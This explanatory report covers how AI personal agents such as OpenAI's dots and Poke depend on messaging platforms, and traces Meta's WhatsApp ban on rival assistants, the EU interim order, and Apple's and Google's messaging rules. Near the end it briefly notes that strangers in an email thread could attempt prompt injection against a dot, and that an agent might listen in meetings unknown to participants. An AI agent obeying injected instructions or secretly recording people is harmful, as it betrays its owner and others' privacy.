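A dot can text its owner only while the companies that run the messaging services allow it. ChatGPT had to leave WhatsApp in January 2026, when WhatsApp's owner, Meta, barred rival AI assistants.

### Why an agent's maker wants to be there

People already check their messaging apps many times a day, so a company that reaches them there doesn't have to persuade them to install anything. Linq sells its service to AI companies on this basis, promising "No app download, just a conversation". The benefit is greatest for small companies that, unlike OpenAI, don't have a popular app. Poke, an assistant from the Palo Alto startup The Interaction Company of California, works by text message. If a messaging service expels Poke, the startup can lose every customer who uses it there.

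In return, the maker gives up some control over how the conversation looks. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, runs its personal agent in its own app. A demonstration in Anthropic's *Claude Duet* shows the agent requesting $640 for a health permit, with one button to approve the payment and another to put it off. The request expires after a few minutes. Ordinary text threads have no equivalent of the approval button, which applies to a single payment and so prevents the owner from approving the wrong one with a stray "ok".

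The maker also depends on the app's owner, who can change the terms, raise the price or close the service to agents. Meta, Apple and Google each have their own assistant to promote (Meta AI, Siri and Gemini).

### ChatGPT on WhatsApp

OpenAI launched 1-800-ChatGPT in December 2024. Americans could phone the number for up to 15 free minutes a month, and people in many other countries could message it on WhatsApp. OpenAI later said that more than 50 million people had used ChatGPT on WhatsApp.

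The service relied on the WhatsApp Business API, which lets a company exchange WhatsApp messages with customers from its own systems. On 15 October 2025, Meta changed the API's terms to exclude general-purpose AI assistants, effective 15 January 2026. The rule covered companies whose main offering on WhatsApp was the AI itself, so an airline could still use a chatbot to answer questions about baggage.

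OpenAI therefore had three months to move its users elsewhere. It advised them to link their WhatsApp number to a ChatGPT account before the deadline so their conversations would appear in ChatGPT's history. Anyone who missed the deadline could still read the thread on their phone but couldn't continue it in ChatGPT.

### Meta's reasons

Meta said it had built the API for businesses to answer customers' questions and send them updates, and that chatbots put a strain on its systems that it had not planned for. Its pricing makes this complaint easier to understand. Businesses pay for many of the messages they send first, such as advertisements, but they could reply for free to a customer who had written in the previous 24 hours. A chatbot sends almost nothing except replies, so it could use the service heavily and pay Meta very little.

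Meta also denied that rivals needed WhatsApp. A spokesperson quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026) said that European regulators' logic "incorrectly assumes the WhatsApp Business API is a key distribution channel" for chatbots. People can get an assistant from an app store or a website, as most ChatGPT users do.

These are reasonable arguments for charging heavy users but weaker ones for a ban, because Meta could have limited the number of messages or set a price that covered its costs. The ban also left Meta's own assistant as the only general-purpose one on WhatsApp.

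### The Italian and EU cases

Italy's competition authority acted first. It had been investigating since July 2025 whether Meta was using WhatsApp to push Meta AI on people, and it widened the case in November to include the new terms. In December it ordered Meta to suspend those terms in Italy while the investigation continued. Meta then exempted Italian phone numbers from the ban. The temporary order did not settle whether Meta had broken the law.

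The European Commission, which enforces competition law across the EU, opened its own case on 4 December 2025 and at first left Italy out to avoid overlapping with the Italian case. According to PPC Land's *EU forces Meta to reopen WhatsApp to rival AI assistants*, the Commission sent Meta its preliminary objections on 9 February 2026, Meta replied on 2 March, and two days later Meta lifted the ban but introduced a fee for AI assistants.

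The fee did not satisfy the European Commission, which on 9 June ordered Meta to restore free access within five working days, on the terms that applied before 15 October 2025. The Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) gives two conditions for such an order: an apparent breach of competition law, and an urgent risk of serious harm that a later ruling couldn't undo.

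On the first condition, the Commission found that WhatsApp appeared to dominate the market for consumer messaging apps in the EEA. It also found that Meta appeared to have abused that position by closing infrastructure that it had built for other companies and already opened to them. The Commission provisionally considered that the fee had the same effect as the ban.

The order was urgent because the AI market moves quickly. Teresa Ribera, who oversees competition policy at the Commission, argued in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (2026) that by the end of a normal investigation the market "could have tipped" towards one company for good. She named ChatGPT, Perplexity, Luzia and Poke among the assistants that the ban had removed. She also stressed that the order required no new engineering, since Meta only had to go back to what it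 had been doing until January.

Meta objected that the Commission had given away a paid product. In a statement quoted in Chan (2026), *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*, Meta called the order "regulatory overreach subsidized by the many European companies that pay" and pointed out that those who benefit include OpenAI and some of the world's largest companies. This is Meta's best point, because a small hotel that pays to message its guests may well wonder why OpenAI shouldn't pay.

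But Meta itself had chosen the restored terms, which already included free replies. A charge for each reply also affects an assistant quite differently from a hotel. If, for illustration, the fee were five cents and an assistant sent a subscriber 20 messages a day, Meta would charge $30 a month for that one person, more than OpenAI charges for ChatGPT Plus. Ribera called the real fee "not economically sustainable for competitors", but Chan notes that she gave no details, so her remarks alone don't show how far the fee exceeded Meta's costs.

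Some rivals probably need WhatsApp more than others. ChatGPT became popular through its own website and app, which supports Meta's argument. Access to Europe's leading messaging app is much harder to replace for an assistant that exists mainly in text threads. The Trump administration has accused the EU of discriminating against American technology companies, but Ribera said half the complainants in this case were American AI companies.

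### Where the EU case stands

Meta appealed to the EU's General Court in August 2026, according to Slaughter and May, the law firm advising it. An appeal doesn't automatically suspend an order. By late October, the Commission had published its full decision. MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reports that the Commission rejected Meta's arguments that rivals didn't need WhatsApp, that technical pressures justified excluding them and that the fee had restored meaningful access.

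The Commission has rarely used this power, and Ribera said it last did so in 2019. Steptoe's *Must Meta open WhatsApp to competing AI assistants* describes a precedent that is encouraging for Meta. In 2001, the Commission imposed interim measures on IMS Health, a company that sold data on drug sales, and the court suspended them within a few months. That order would have made IMS Health license something it had refused to share with competitors. The WhatsApp order restores access that rivals already had, which may make it easier to defend.

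The order lasts until the Commission finishes its main investigation, or until June 2029 at the latest. If Meta disobeys, the Commission can fine it up to 10% of its annual turnover.

OpenAI's description of 1-800-ChatGPT still includes WhatsApp, although this doesn't show which countries the service works in. The company has announced no plan to put dots on WhatsApp. It has offered dots in the EEA since 2 December, so it could presumably rely on the order to bring them to WhatsApp in Europe for free. For now, Europeans can't text a dot, although Americans can through services that no such order covers.

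### Apple's rules for iMessage

Apple (2023) requires companies that use Messages for Business, its formal route for companies, to have live agents during business hours and a messaging provider it has approved. In an older Q&A, Apple recommends a mixture of bots and people, and rules out services that use only virtual agents.

Apple requires an automated agent to identify itself at the start of a conversation, according to Bird's *Apple Messages for Business*, a guide from a company that sells messaging services. If a person takes over, the customer must see a notice and shouldn't have to repeat anything. Infobip's *Apple Messages for Business*, from another provider, adds that companies may not send unsolicited messages and must tell customers to expect important notifications about an account or earlier transaction before sending them.

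In June 2026, Apple approved Poke under this system. TechCrunch's *Apple approves Poke as the first AI agent* (2026) reports that Apple verified that the startup could offer live support if necessary and that Poke clearly identified itself as an AI. Poke's makers submitted testimonies from their messaging providers, replaced links in the text with previews and adopted Apple's style for buttons. Co-founder Marvin von Hagen said meeting the standards took a couple of months and would take other companies about as long.

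Poke's makers pay Apple for each user. Von Hagen would not give the price but said it was significantly lower than Meta's. He had reasons to favour Apple, which had just admitted his product, over Meta, which had banned it. Still, a fee per user is easier for an assistant's maker to afford than a fee per message, because it does not rise when a customer sends more messages.

Poke's approval shows that Apple will accept a general-purpose agent, but not that it has approved dots. The business rules seem a poor fit for dots because a dot texts first about whatever it considers relevant, and OpenAI mentions no human agent who could take over the thread. Messages for Business also hides customers' phone numbers, so OpenAI would have needed another way to match a text to an account. All this is further evidence that dots use ordinary iMessage.

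If so, dots are in a less secure position than Poke. Apple has no published procedure for admitting an AI agent to ordinary iMessage. In December 2023, it blocked Beeper Mini, an unofficial app that let Android phones use iMessage, saying it did so to "protect our users", as Gurman (2023) reported in *Apple says it shut down the Beeper Mini app*. Linq's case may differ, because Beeper Mini made Android phones look like Apple devices to Apple's servers, while Linq may use real ones. Linq also advertises its service openly, so Apple has probably had time to object.

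Apple and OpenAI are in court over trade secrets, which gives OpenAI another reason not to assume Apple will keep allowing dots on iMessage. If Apple blocked them, OpenAI might be able to move iPhone owners to RCS, which iPhones have supported since 2024. The owners could keep texting their dots but would lose the blue bubbles and perhaps some encryption.

### Google's rules for RCS

Google's formal route for AI agents is RCS for Business. A company registers through one of Google's partners, and Google verifies the brand. Carriers can also influence whether the company may start sending messages on their networks. The company needs customers' consent to message them and must let them opt out.

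Google promotes Jio Haptik, whose AI agents act for brands, so artificial intelligence is not an obstacle in itself. A dot works for its owner rather than a brand, but it texts only someone who has turned texting on, so it should meet the consent requirement without much difficulty.

Neither Apple nor Google appears to have commented publicly on dots, and Apple was not immediately available when TechCrunch asked it about Poke. The clearest sign of Apple's attitude is therefore its approval of Poke, which came with conditions that OpenAI may not have had to meet.

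### Where rival agents work

Not every personal agent depends on somebody else's messaging app. The dates below are all in 2026.

| Agent | Where people message it | Who can use it | Launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse (Meta) | Its own app | Free; launched in the United States | 8 September |
| Dot (OpenAI) | ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft Teams; iMessage or RCS | Paying subscribers; texting only for Pro in the United States | 29 September; texting from 28 October |
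| Claude Duet (Anthropic) | Its own app for iPhone, Android and the web | Pro and Max subscribers in the United States, by waitlist | 21 October, as a research preview |
| Poke (The Interaction Company) | SMS, Telegram and iMessage; WhatsApp in some markets | General public; iMessage at first by invitation to existing users | March; iMessage from June |

Duet resembles a dot in most respects except its channel. Anthropic describes it as an agent that briefs its owner every morning and then "goes quiet until something needs you". It brings over memory and connected apps from Claude and keeps everything in one thread. *Claude Duet Is Anthropic's Answer to Muse, Grok Bot and OpenAI Dots* (Quintet, 2026) reports that Anthropic released it as a separate app. No messaging company can remove it, although Apple and Google still control the app stores. But Anthropic has to persuade people to install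 and open another app, and subscribers have to join a waitlist first.

Poke's makers have taken the opposite approach, offering it on several services to spread the risk. When Meta closed WhatsApp to Poke, people could still reach it by SMS or on Telegram, which has long allowed bots. TechCrunch reported that Poke's traffic had reached a total of about 100 million messages by June. People also use the agents Instinct and Town mainly through messages. *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse* (Forlini, 2026) names Instinct and Muse as competitors to dots.

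OpenAI's approach falls between these two. Losing iMessage would be an inconvenience for OpenAI because its subscribers can always go back to the ChatGPT app, but losing a major channel could threaten the business of Poke's makers. Meta owns WhatsApp, so it could offer Muse there without another company's permission, though regulators would probably take an interest.

### Email and meetings

OpenAI has announced email as the next channel. Keverenge reports that each dot will soon have its own email address. Owners will be able to copy their dot into a thread about a meeting, and it will look for a time that suits everyone.

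Email would make OpenAI less dependent on any one company because providers exchange messages using common standards. No single company can exclude dots from email as Meta excluded ChatGPT from WhatsApp, although a provider could still filter a dot's messages as spam.

But email would also remove texting's simplest protection, which is that only the owner can write to the dot. Anyone else in a scheduling thread could attempt a prompt injection. OpenAI would need to decide whether strangers can write to a dot's address directly and whether the dot may reply to them without asking its owner.

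OpenAI is also working on help during live meetings. A dot would take notes, answer its owner's questions privately and start follow-up work before the meeting ended. The other participants might not know that an agent was listening. Critics raised a similar objection to the Apple Messages plugin.
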